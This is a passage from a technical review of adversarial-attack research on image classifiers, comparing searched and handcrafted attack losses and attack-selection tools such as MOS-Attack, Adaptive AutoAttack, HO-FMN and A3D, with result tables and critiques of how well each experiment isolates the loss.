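The last two ImageNet rows look more like the results for the Wong, Rice and Kolter model in the earlier sections. In these rows, cross-entropy and the margin loss find almost the same number of errors, and APGD-All is more than 2 points stronger than either. A benefit of this kind would be expected if searched losses work by spreading their weight over a few wrong classes. With a thousand classes, cross-entropy can put more of each step into unlikely classes, and the margin loss leaves out more alternatives. But this is weak support for that explanation, because the ImageNet models differ from the CIFAR-10 models in many ways besides the number of classes.

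The change from BS3 to BS2 may be due to chance. BS2 won seven times in all, and if the dataset made no difference, at least four of those wins would fall on the five ImageNet models about 6% of the time. In the 2021 test at 8/255, BS2 and BS3 were within a few images of each other on average, so someone choosing one formula for a new model would probably lose little by picking the wrong one. Guo and colleagues would have to publish the rates for all eight losses to settle whether the change is real.

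### Searched and handcrafted losses inside MOS-Attack

Guo and colleagues also compared two smaller versions of MOS-Attack. MOS-3 combines three handcrafted losses (cross-entropy, the margin and DLR), and MOS-3* combines three searched ones (BS2, BS3 and BS4). Both use the same optimiser and number of steps, so this looks like a direct test of one kind of loss against the other. The table gives success rates in percent on the four models they tested, with one copy per image.

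| Model | MOS-3 (handcrafted) | MOS-3* (searched) | Cross-entropy alone | APGD-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 31.19 | 33.51 | 31.43 | 33.50 |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 31.63 | 33.91 | 31.89 | 33.94 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 30.23 | 33.03 | 30.45 | 33.06 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 58.82 | 60.86 | 59.02 | 61.26 |

The searched version is 2.0 to 2.8 points stronger. Using three copies instead of one hardly improves the handcrafted version, which is still weaker on every model than the searched version with one copy.

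However, MOS-3 is a poor baseline because it does worse on all four models than cross-entropy alone, which is one of its three losses. Combining handcrafted losses in this way apparently weakens them, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. MOS-3* beats the margin loss in Yamamura and colleagues' runs by 1.26, 0.67, 0.75 and 1.98 points. These differences are a fairer estimate of what the searched losses add, even though the margin runs had twice as many steps.

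Combining the searched losses doesn't help much either. MOS-3* with one copy matches APGD-All on the three CIFAR-10 models and is 0.4 points behind on ImageNet. The full eight-loss attack with one copy is behind APGD-All on 16 of the 17 models. With five copies it roughly matches APGD-All but needs five gradients per step instead of one. A tester who already knew which searched loss to use would get about the same result from a single run with that loss.

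Guo and colleagues present MOS-8 as slightly better than APGD-All because it uses five copies rather than eight attacks. It takes less computation than running all eight losses separately, and it avoids having to choose one. On ImageNet, though, APGD-All has the better average rank, so the main advantage of combining losses is the reduced computation.

### Which losses the same perturbation maximises

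MOS-3* came out of an analysis of how the eight losses overlap. Guo and colleagues ran the full attack with eight copies per image, rescaled each loss to a common range, and looked for a small subset of copies that still reached nearly the highest value of every loss. Choosing such a subset exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so they gave each copy a weight between 0 and 1, penalised the sum of the weights, and optimised them by gradient descent. They kept copies with a weight above 0.85.

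They counted a loss as high on a copy if it reached at least 75% of its highest value across the eight copies. All eight losses were high on most of the copies they kept, which fits the result that one copy does nearly as well as several.

After removing those copies, they compared architectures. The two groups from the gradient analysis (BS1 and BS2 in one, the six losses that use the true label in the other) led on both datasets. The distribution of groups was similar across architectures, except for some unusual groups on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, which is Chen's network and the only one on which BS1 was the best single loss.

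The stability is some evidence that the relationships among these losses come from their formulas rather than from one network. It is weaker evidence about attack strength. Whether a loss contains the label is the same on every model, and that alone could produce the two groups. Two losses can also peak on the same copy even when one is much better at guiding an attack to it.

MOS-3* combines BS2 from one group with BS3 and BS4 from the other. The handcrafted version contains only losses from the group that uses the label, so its weakness could come partly from a lack of variety. Guo and colleagues could have checked this by replacing just one handcrafted loss with BS2, but they don't report doing so.

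### A different optimiser with the margin loss

The strongest handcrafted competitor in Guo and colleagues' comparison changes the optimiser instead of the loss. Yamamura and colleagues' Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) keeps APGD's step-size rule but moves in a different direction. At step k, it uses

$$s_k=\nabla f(x_k)+\beta_k\,s_{k-1},$$

where f is the loss, here the margin, and $s_{k-1}$ is the previous direction. The number $\beta_k$ depends on how the gradient changed since the last step. ACG takes the sign of each entry of $s_k$, as an L∞ attack normally does with the gradient.

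Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and APGD on 64 models. With five restarts each, ACG found more errors than APGD on all but one model. A single run of ACG was at least as strong as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the models, and the two methods took nearly the same time per step.

Guo and colleagues took their ACG figures from that paper. ACG ran for 100 steps with five restarts, using 500 gradients per image, while MOS-8 with five copies used 250. ACG beat every other attack in their comparison on 3 of the 12 CIFAR-10 models (Chen's ResNet-50 and Sehwag's two networks). On all five ImageNet models, APGD-All was stronger than ACG by 0.7 to 1.5 points, with far fewer steps per loss.

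The results on the two Sehwag models are suspect. ACG's success rates are 44.79% and 40.18%, whereas the union of Guo and colleagues' forty APGD runs reaches only 44.40% and 39.73%. ACG beats that union on no other model. The two groups may have attacked different versions of the networks. Xia and colleagues used a Sehwag model for one of their searches, and APGD with the margin loss had a success rate of 43.63% on it, almost the same as Yamamura and colleagues' 43.62% on the ResNet-18. With cross-entropy, Xia and colleagues got 42.70% and Guo and colleagues got 41.57%. Half as many steps would hardly explain that 1.1-point difference. Because one search used a Sehwag model, Sehwag's networks are also not clean examples of unseen models.

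Guo and colleagues' table can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser, because ACG changes the optimiser and uses a handcrafted loss, but a comparison on older models can. Six of the seven models in the 2021 held-out test also appear by name in Yamamura and colleagues' results. On the four of these where the margin was the best handcrafted loss, the two papers' baselines agree to within 0.08 points, so both groups probably attacked the same networks. The table gives success rates in percent at 8/255, with 100 steps per run.

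| Model | Margin, APGD | Margin, ACG | Margin, ACG, five restarts | BS5, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 39.38 | 39.68 | 40.03 | 40.20 |
| Engstrom 2019 | 47.69 | 48.43 | 49.25 | 49.88 |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 43.53 | 43.97 | 44.36 | 44.83 |
| Rice 2020 | 44.69 | 45.25 | 45.69 | 46.14 |
| Wang 2019 | 41.85 | 42.12 | 42.57 | 42.69 |
| Wong 2020 | 54.02 | 54.75 | 55.44 | 56.38 |
| Average | 45.19 | 45.70 | 46.22 | 46.69 |

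Replacing the margin loss with BS5 while keeping APGD adds 1.49 points on average across these six models, about three times the 0.51 points gained by keeping the margin loss and replacing APGD with ACG. BS5 with one run also beats ACG with five runs on every model.

The gains may overlap, though. The margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong class has the highest logit. On the CIFAR-10 models, that class changed at least once for 42% of images under ACG, but for only 1.4% under APGD. In 96% of the cases where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two attacks ended up pushing towards different classes. APGD with the margin loss thus tends to stay with its initial target class, and ACG's advantage seems to come from trying others. A searched loss gives other classes some weight from the beginning, which may fix the same weakness. If so, ACG with BS5 would improve on APGD with BS5 by less than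 half a point. Neither group ran ACG with a searched loss.

The most informative model to try this on would be one that Ding and colleagues trained with MMA, a method that tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. With five restarts and the margin loss, ACG had a success rate of 55.77% on it, compared with 49.67% for APGD, by far the largest difference among the 64 models. If a searched loss under plain APGD closed most of that gap, it would be good evidence that BS losses also help where a standard attack fails badly. Neither the 2021 test nor MOS-Attack includes this model.

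### New handcrafted losses

MOS-Attack seems to be the only published attack that re-uses the BS formulas. Other researchers have continued to improve individual attacks by hand. T-MIFPE, the rescaled cross-entropy from the gradient analysis, comes close to BS5 on four CIFAR-10 models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation with Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie et al., 2025) evaluated adversarially trained ImageNet models on many more images than the 5,000 in Guo and colleagues' test, and compared individual attacks with ensembles.

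One simple handcrafted alternative is to take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y.$$

Like the ordinary margin, the loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but its gradient is different. If r is the runner-up, the weight on r is $p_r(1+p_y-p_r)$, and the weight on any other wrong class c is $p_c(p_y-p_r)$. For the logits 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, with the first belonging to the correct class, the three wrong classes get 0.88, 0.08 and 0.03 of their total weight. This puts the loss between BS5 and BS1 on the scale from cross-entropy to the margin.

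The probability margin spreads weight across classes early in the attack and concentrates it on the runner-up at the end, without a search or a constant to tune. When the model is confident in the true class, the weights are close to those of cross-entropy, except that the runner-up counts about double. At the boundary, $p_y$ equals $p_r$ and all the weight goes to the runner-up. One weakness it shares with cross-entropy is that its gradient vanishes when $p_y$ rounds to 1.

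Nobody seems to have compared the probability margin with BS1 to BS5 on the same models with the same optimiser. Searched losses won 17 times in Guo and colleagues' test, but only against four handcrafted losses, all from 2020 or earlier.

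## Choosing a loss afresh for each model from a fixed list

BS1 to BS5 come from a search that one group ran once, and others can reuse the formulas on new models. Several groups have instead built tools that run a new search for each model. These tools choose a loss from a short list of known ones, along with the attack algorithm and its settings. If the chosen loss keeps changing from model to model, that is evidence against loss transfer, unless the change is due to noise or to something else the tool also varied.

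### The losses in Adaptive AutoAttack

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that looks for an attack suited to one particular defence. It has five base losses, of which cross-entropy, the margin (under the name "hinge") and DLR are familiar. The fourth, "L1", is minus the score of the true class, the same function as the tree Neg(Mul(z, q)) in AutoLoss-AR. The fifth, logit matching, pulls the logits of the attacked image towards those of a real image from another class.

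Each base loss comes in three forms. The untargeted form pushes the image away from its true class. The targeted form pushes it towards a chosen wrong class, and the tool can try several of the most probable wrong classes. The third form is the difference between the other two, so it raises the target's score and lowers the true class's score. The tool can compute each loss from logits or probabilities, except cross-entropy, which always uses probabilities. This gives 27 losses, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ trees up to the depth of cross-entropy in AutoLoss-AR.

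Some of the 27 are the same attack under different names, although Yao and colleagues don't discuss this. For the cat picture with logits 5, 3 and 1, and truck as the target, the difference form of cross-entropy is the log-probability of truck minus that of cat, −4.14 − (−0.14) = −4. This equals the truck logit minus the cat logit, 1 − 5, because the softmax denominators cancel. L1 in difference form on logits gives the same number, and so does the targeted margin as long as the true class has the highest logit apart from the target. L1 on probabilities is $-p_y$, which gives the same attack as cross-entropy unless rounding interferes.

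### How the tool searches

Some defences contain operations, such as JPEG compression of the input, that make the gradient unreliable without removing the adversarial examples. Adaptive AutoAttack first looks for these operations by trying to delete layers or replace their gradients with those of a simpler function. It keeps the version of the network on which APGD with cross-entropy works best, makes the adversarial images on that version, and tests them on the original model.

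It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one as follows:

1. Set aside the images that an earlier attack in the sequence already fools, and draw 100 of the rest.
2. Try 64 attacks on them. Each combines one of eight algorithms with a loss and with settings such as the number of steps.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, keep the best 4 of those and test them on 400, and add the winner to the sequence.

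A statistical model, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, guides the partly random choice of the 64 attacks in step 2. It compares the settings of the best trials so far with those of the rest, and proposes settings more typical of the best. Step 3 is called successive halving, although here it discards three quarters of the candidates each time. Choosing one attack takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attacks on single images. An AutoLoss-AR search runs up to 5 million, but each has only ten steps, while an attack here can have hundreds.

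An image counts as an error if any of the three attacks fools the model. When two candidates fool the same number of images, their cross-entropy values break the tie.

### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences, using L∞ limits of 4/255 or about 8/255. On ten of them, they report that the tool found more adversarial examples, making adversarial accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack. The table shows these ten defences, with the first attack in each sequence.

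| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | First attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen 2017, detector | 6.17% | 3.04% | FAB, untargeted |
| Guo 2018, input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | APGD, probability margin |
| Xiao 2020, 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | APGD, L1 on probabilities |
| Xiao 2020, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | NES, probability margin |
| Xiao 2020, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | Square Attack, margin |
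| Stutz 2020, detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | Square Attack, DLR |
| Grathwohl 2020 with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | APGD, margin |
| Wu 2020 with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | PGD, DLR on probabilities |
| Grathwohl 2020 with random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% | APGD, targeted L1 |
| Hu 2019, detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | PGD, targeted L1 on probabilities |

The figure of 50.8 comes from the Stutz defence when the tool may combine eight attacks instead of three, which lowers accuracy to 26.87%.

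These gains are much larger than anything BS1 to BS5 achieved, but few of them are clearly due to the loss. NES, which estimates gradients by querying the model at nearby points, took the adversarially trained Xiao model from 63.56% to 17.70%, but it became available only when Yao and colleagues raised the time limit from 1 second per image to 30. They attribute most of the gain on the Grathwohl model with JPEG and reverse sigmoid to removing the reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the output. For the random rotations, they cite settings that need more computation, as well as different algorithms and losses.

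The paper credits the losses for the 8.7-point gain on the first Xiao model. But the first attack on that model lowers the probability of the true class, as the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack does, and the second explicitly uses cross-entropy. Unless rounding made the difference, the number of steps or restarts is a more likely explanation.

The detectors are better evidence for choosing the loss to suit the defence. A detector rejects suspicious inputs, so a successful attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector, which is a different goal from the one BS1 to BS5 stand in for. Stutz and colleagues' defence rejects predictions with low confidence, so an attack on it needs a confident error. One of the attacks the tool found for it maximises the gap between the top two probabilities, and Yao and colleagues note that this resembles the objective of an attack the defence's inventors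 had designed by hand. The Hu defence calls for a less confident error. A relatively weak attack worked on it because it did not make the classifier overconfident, which the detector would have noticed. BS1, BS2 and BS5 would probably do badly against the Stutz defence, since they pull an image towards the point where the prediction is least certain.

On models that rely on adversarial training alone, a new search gained almost nothing. For five such models from RobustBench, the robust accuracy it measured differed from AutoAttack's by between −0.08 and +0.02 percentage points. On one of them, Carmon 2019, robust accuracy was 59.51% under Adaptive AutoAttack and 59.53% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.80% under BS5 alone in the 2021 held-out test. The five searches took 565 to 761 minutes each on one GPU, and every evaluation took longer than AutoAttack once the time to run the resulting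 attacks was included. This supports using a fixed attack on such models, but not necessarily a fixed loss, because AutoAttack already combines several losses.

### Which losses the tool chose

Yao and colleagues list the loss of every attack found, but the first attack in each sequence is the most informative because, as they explain, noise in the tie-breaker decides the choice when no candidate succeeds on any of the remaining images. Going by the listed names, the first attack used the margin loss on nine defences, L1 on six, DLR on five and cross-entropy on two. On the other two, the first attack was FAB, which has its own loss. They conclude that cross-entropy is a questionable default.

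Much of this variety disappears when one groups the losses by what they compute:

| What the first attack raises | Names in the tool | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong logit relative to the true one | Margin; L1 and cross-entropy in difference form | 7 |
| A wrong probability relative to the true one | Margin on probabilities; L1 in difference form | 6 |
| DLR, on logits or probabilities | DLR | 5 |
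| Cross-entropy or an equivalent | Cross-entropy; L1 on probabilities | 3 |
| The target's logit alone | Targeted L1 | 1 |
| FAB's built-in loss | None | 2 |

Some kind of margin loss was thus best on 13 of the 24 defences. On six of these it was the probability margin, counting its targeted version.

On the five RobustBench models, DLR came first once, the probability margin twice and the logit margin twice, but no sequence did noticeably better than AutoAttack. Chance could easily produce this pattern of winners. Suppose two losses are equally strong, but on 4% of the 400 images in the last round of the search, one succeeds where the other fails. Their totals will typically differ by 4 images, or 1 percentage point, which is about the difference between the margin and DLR in Croce and Hein's averages.

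Yao and colleagues ran the search three times on 14 of the defences and found that the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 0.53 points, and usually below 0.2. But they list the chosen losses for only one run, so readers can't check whether the search chose the same loss each time. Accuracy could stay stable even if the chosen loss changed, since several losses may do equally well. On one model, for instance, they found that the best attacks all had similar strength.

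Yao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the loss when they cut the list to cross-entropy and L1, untargeted and on logits, and searched again on nine defences. The full list scored 3.0 points better on average. However, the short list contains neither the margin loss nor DLR. In Croce and Hein's comparison, which used the same loss on every model, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss gained about 4.5 points. The 3.0 points may therefore come from having a good loss on the list rather than from choosing afresh for each model. To measure the benefit of choosing afresh, the control would have to use one good loss, such as DLR, on all nine defences.

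A related test added four useless losses, made by giving cross-entropy a random sign, and eight useless attacks. Average accuracy across eight defences rose only from 9.96% to 10.30%, and fell back to 9.97% when the tool could try 96 attacks instead of 64. The search can evidently discard a loss that doesn't work, but that is much easier than ranking two good ones.

### Tuning a minimum-norm attack with HO-FMN

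Most of the attacks so far work within a fixed limit on the size of the change. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model, so a single run gives the adversarial accuracy at every limit. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) follows the gradient of a loss, as PGD does, but adjusts the limit as it goes. When the current image fools the model, FMN shrinks the limit by a percentage that starts at 5% and decreases during the run. Otherwise, it enlarges the limit. The original version of FMN uses the margin loss.

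*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), which extends a shorter 2023 paper, makes the parts of this attack interchangeable. The user can choose from three losses (cross-entropy, the margin and DLR) and four optimiser options. Two of these are gradient descent with different step-size schedules, and the other two are Adam and AdaMax, which adapt the step size automatically. This gives twelve combinations, each with numerical settings such as learning rate and momentum.

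For every model, Mura and colleagues tune each of the twelve combinations separately, using Bayesian optimisation to minimise the median perturbation, the size of change that fools the model on half the images. The first 8 trials use settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges. A Gaussian process, a regression model that also estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts the median for untried settings. Each later trial uses settings that look promising or whose outcome is very uncertain, and its result updates the prediction. After 32 trials, they keep the best settings for each combination.

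Each trial runs 200 steps on 128 images, so tuning all twelve combinations takes 12 × 32 × 128 × 200, or about 10 million image gradients. This is a fifth of the upper estimate for an AutoLoss-AR search.

Mura and colleagues tested 12 robust models from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The best combination used DLR on all nine CIFAR-10 models and one ImageNet model, and the margin loss on the other two ImageNet models. They publish only the top three combinations for each model. On five models, two of these three use the same optimiser and schedule but different losses, which allows a fairer comparison of the losses. The table gives the median perturbations for these pairs in units of 1/255, where a smaller value means a stronger attack.

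| Model | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-106-16 | 13.189 | 13.190 | – |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | – | 13.20 | 13.25 |
| Sehwag, ResNet-152 | 12.78 | 12.75 | – |
| Gowal, ResNet-18 | 11.18 | 11.11 | – |
| Liu, Swin-L (ImageNet) | 4.11 | 4.37 | – |

On the four CIFAR-10 models, the losses differ by at most 0.6%. DLR took first place on the Rebuffi network in combination with Adam, but tied with the margin loss under plain gradient descent. The table leaves out larger differences because a loss that did badly would not reach the top three. On the other five CIFAR-10 models, DLR took all three places, and the best combination with another loss was behind the winner by at least 0.6% to 2.7%, depending on the model. DLR therefore seems a slightly better choice for this attack on CIFAR-10, which supports transferring a loss between models. The authors also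 say that DLR works well across models. They suggest that dividing by a gap between logits keeps the gradient on a similar scale everywhere, which makes the step size easier to tune.

The margin's 6% lead on Swin-L is harder to dismiss. Swin-L is a transformer, and BS1 to BS5 were not tested on transformers. But it is also an ImageNet model, and the best BS formula changed on ImageNet too, so one can't tell whether the architecture or the dataset caused the lead. Mura and colleagues also didn't repeat the tuning to see how much the medians vary between runs.

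The optimiser can matter much more than this. On one of the ImageNet models, a ConvNeXt-L network, all three leading combinations used the DLR loss. The median perturbation was 3.2/255 with AdaMax and 4.0/255, a quarter larger, with gradient descent and the second schedule.

Mura and colleagues also ran ordinary APGD on the same models, and cross-entropy found more errors than DLR on all three ImageNet models, by 3, 9 and 15 images out of 1,000. In the tuned minimum-norm attack, cross-entropy was not among the top three losses on any of them. The ranking of two losses can apparently reverse on the same model when the algorithm changes. The different measures may partly explain this, because APGD's result counts errors at 4/255 while the tuning uses the median. Still, if two tools select different losses for two models, the difference may come from the tools rather than the models.

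The final test of HO-FMN used 1,000 separate images and counted errors at the usual limits. On four of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the combination ranked first in tuning found fewer errors than one ranked second or third. The differences are only 4 to 7 images, which again suggests that the ranking of the top combinations depends partly on luck.

Mura and colleagues state that users have to retune numerical settings, such as the learning rate, for every new model because the best settings may change. This is an assumption behind their method, and they did not test settings tuned on one model on another. The tuned settings do vary widely. For DLR with gradient descent and the original schedule, the tuned learning rate ranges from 0.03 to 0.31 across ten models. A loss might therefore work on a new model even if its old learning rate does not, and someone who reused both unchanged could mistakenly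 blame the loss.

### Attacks found on one model and run on others

*A3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) searches for a sequence of up to three attacks, choosing the algorithm, loss, perturbation size and number of steps for each. Its base losses are those of Adaptive AutoAttack without logit matching, giving seven versions in total on logits or probabilities. To save time, the researchers searched on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ran the resulting attacks on other CIFAR-10 defences without searching again, an experiment not reported for the other two tools.

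An earlier tool, *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) by Mao and colleagues, also searches for a sequence. It uses the genetic algorithm NSGA-II, which found good sequences faster than Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning. According to Sun and colleagues, it searches over the attack algorithm, the perturbation size and the number of steps. The loss changes only when the tool picks an attack algorithm with a different built-in loss, so the paper provides little evidence about losses in particular.

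Sun and colleagues compared five search methods, each of which produced its own sequence. Differential evolution produced the strongest L∞ attack, which left the ResNet-50 with 50.8% accuracy, against 53.2% for the best of four standard attacks. It also beat the standard attacks on all seven other CIFAR-10 models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points on four of them and by 12 to 31 points on models trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and manifold regularisation, where the standard attacks were much too weak. But the sequence took six to eight times as long to run as the 50-step attacks in the comparison, and most of it targets each wrong class in turn, which none of the four standard attacks does. The loss is therefore only one of several possible reasons for the gains.

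The attack sequence found on the ResNet-50 left the feature-scattering model with 38.4% accuracy on 500 images, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Yao and colleagues tested Adaptive AutoAttack with a search on the feature-scattering model itself, which left 37.11% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 36.74%. The reused sequence was therefore roughly as strong as one found for that defence.

In all five of the searches for L2 attacks in *A3D*, the first attack in the resulting sequence used the same algorithm, MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong classes one after another. This makes the losses easier to compare. The table shows the loss and number of steps in that first attack, and the accuracy remaining after the whole sequence.

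| Search method | Loss | Steps | ResNet-50 (search model) | Feature scattering | Interpolation | Manifold regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | DLR | 25 | 58.4% | 55.4% | 52.2% | 33.4% |
| Particle swarm | DLR | 50 | 57.6% | 54.0% | 51.2% | 27.0% |
| NSGA-II | Cross-entropy | 50 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 26.2% |
| Differential evolution | Margin | 25 | 58.2% | 57.2% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
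| Random search | Margin | 31 | 58.2% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 69.6% |

On the search model, the five sequences differ by at most 0.8 points, or 4 images. On the model with manifold regularisation, the two that begin with the margin leave about 70% accuracy, while the other three leave between 26% and 33%. The first and fourth rows are the closest comparison because their first attacks have the same number of steps and the same limit, and differ only in the loss. Their results are almost equal on the search model but 37 points apart on the model with manifold regularisation.

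The later attacks in these sequences also differ, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but they probably don't explain the gap. After its first attack, the local-search sequence has only 6 more steps, within a smaller limit, whereas the differential evolution sequence has 68. The L∞ results fit the same pattern. The particle swarm optimisation sequence targets the wrong classes with the margin only and leaves 63.0% on the interpolation model. The differential evolution sequence also targets them with cross-entropy and leaves 36.6%. Sun and colleagues don't comment on the pattern, and it is unclear why the margin fails on these models.

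This is the best evidence from the three tools that the right loss depends on the defence. It also shows why reusing searched losses is risky. Good and bad losses can look equally strong on a well-behaved search model, so the search may not select one that also works on a difficult defence. The published tests of BS1 to BS5 don't include models like the last three in the table, so we don't know whether these losses would do as well there as DLR did or fail as the margin loss did.

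Sun and colleagues also report gains on other datasets. The L∞ sequence from differential evolution lowers accuracy further than the best standard attack does, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on seven CIFAR-100 models and by 1.8 to 3.0 points on four adversarially trained ImageNet models. They say they used one source model for all defended models, but they don't explicitly say that it was the CIFAR-10 network here. If it was, the whole sequence carried over to datasets with ten and a hundred times as many classes. The sequence again took longer to run than the standard attacks.

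In a smaller experiment, they searched on three networks and tested the resulting sequences on five others. Two of the searches returned the same sequence, including the number of steps. Since the searches were random, both had probably scored the same list of candidates, and the same one scored best on both networks. The third search found a sequence with different losses. The two sequences differed by at most 1.2 points on the five test networks, so the choice of search network made little difference.

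### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Testing whether the best loss changes from model to model would require running every loss on every model with the same algorithm, number of steps, starting points and images. A fixed step size may still suit one loss better than another. An L∞ attack with APGD mostly avoids this problem, but other attacks would need the step size tuned separately for each loss and model, with the same number of trials for each.

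The useful result would be the full table of accuracies, which none of these papers publishes. If $a(\ell, m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ under an attack with loss $\ell$, the cost of using one loss everywhere is

$$C(\ell)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big(a(\ell,m)-\min_{\ell'}a(\ell',m)\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of models. A near-tie adds almost nothing to this cost, even if it changes the winner. By a similar measure, always using BS5 with APGD cost only about 0.04 points at 8/255 in the 2021 test, compared with the best of the ten searched attacks on each model. In the L2 results of *A3D*, always using the sequence from differential evolution would cost 45 points on the manifold-regularisation model alone.

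A loss can win on a set of images by chance, which would exaggerate the benefit of choosing afresh for each model. To avoid this, one could choose each model's loss on half the images and measure the benefit on the other half. Repeating the runs with different random starts would show how often the same loss wins.

The list should include BS1 to BS5 and cross-entropy with rescaled logits, since none of the three tools includes them. The models should include some on which standard attacks fail, because the choice of loss seems to matter most on those. Running ten losses on 24 models, with 100 steps on each of 10,000 images, would take 240 million gradients, about as many as five AutoLoss-AR searches.

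A 2026 study on language models used the same design to test whether attack algorithms transfer. AI agents searched over algorithms while the loss stayed fixed, and the algorithms they found also worked on models not used in the search.
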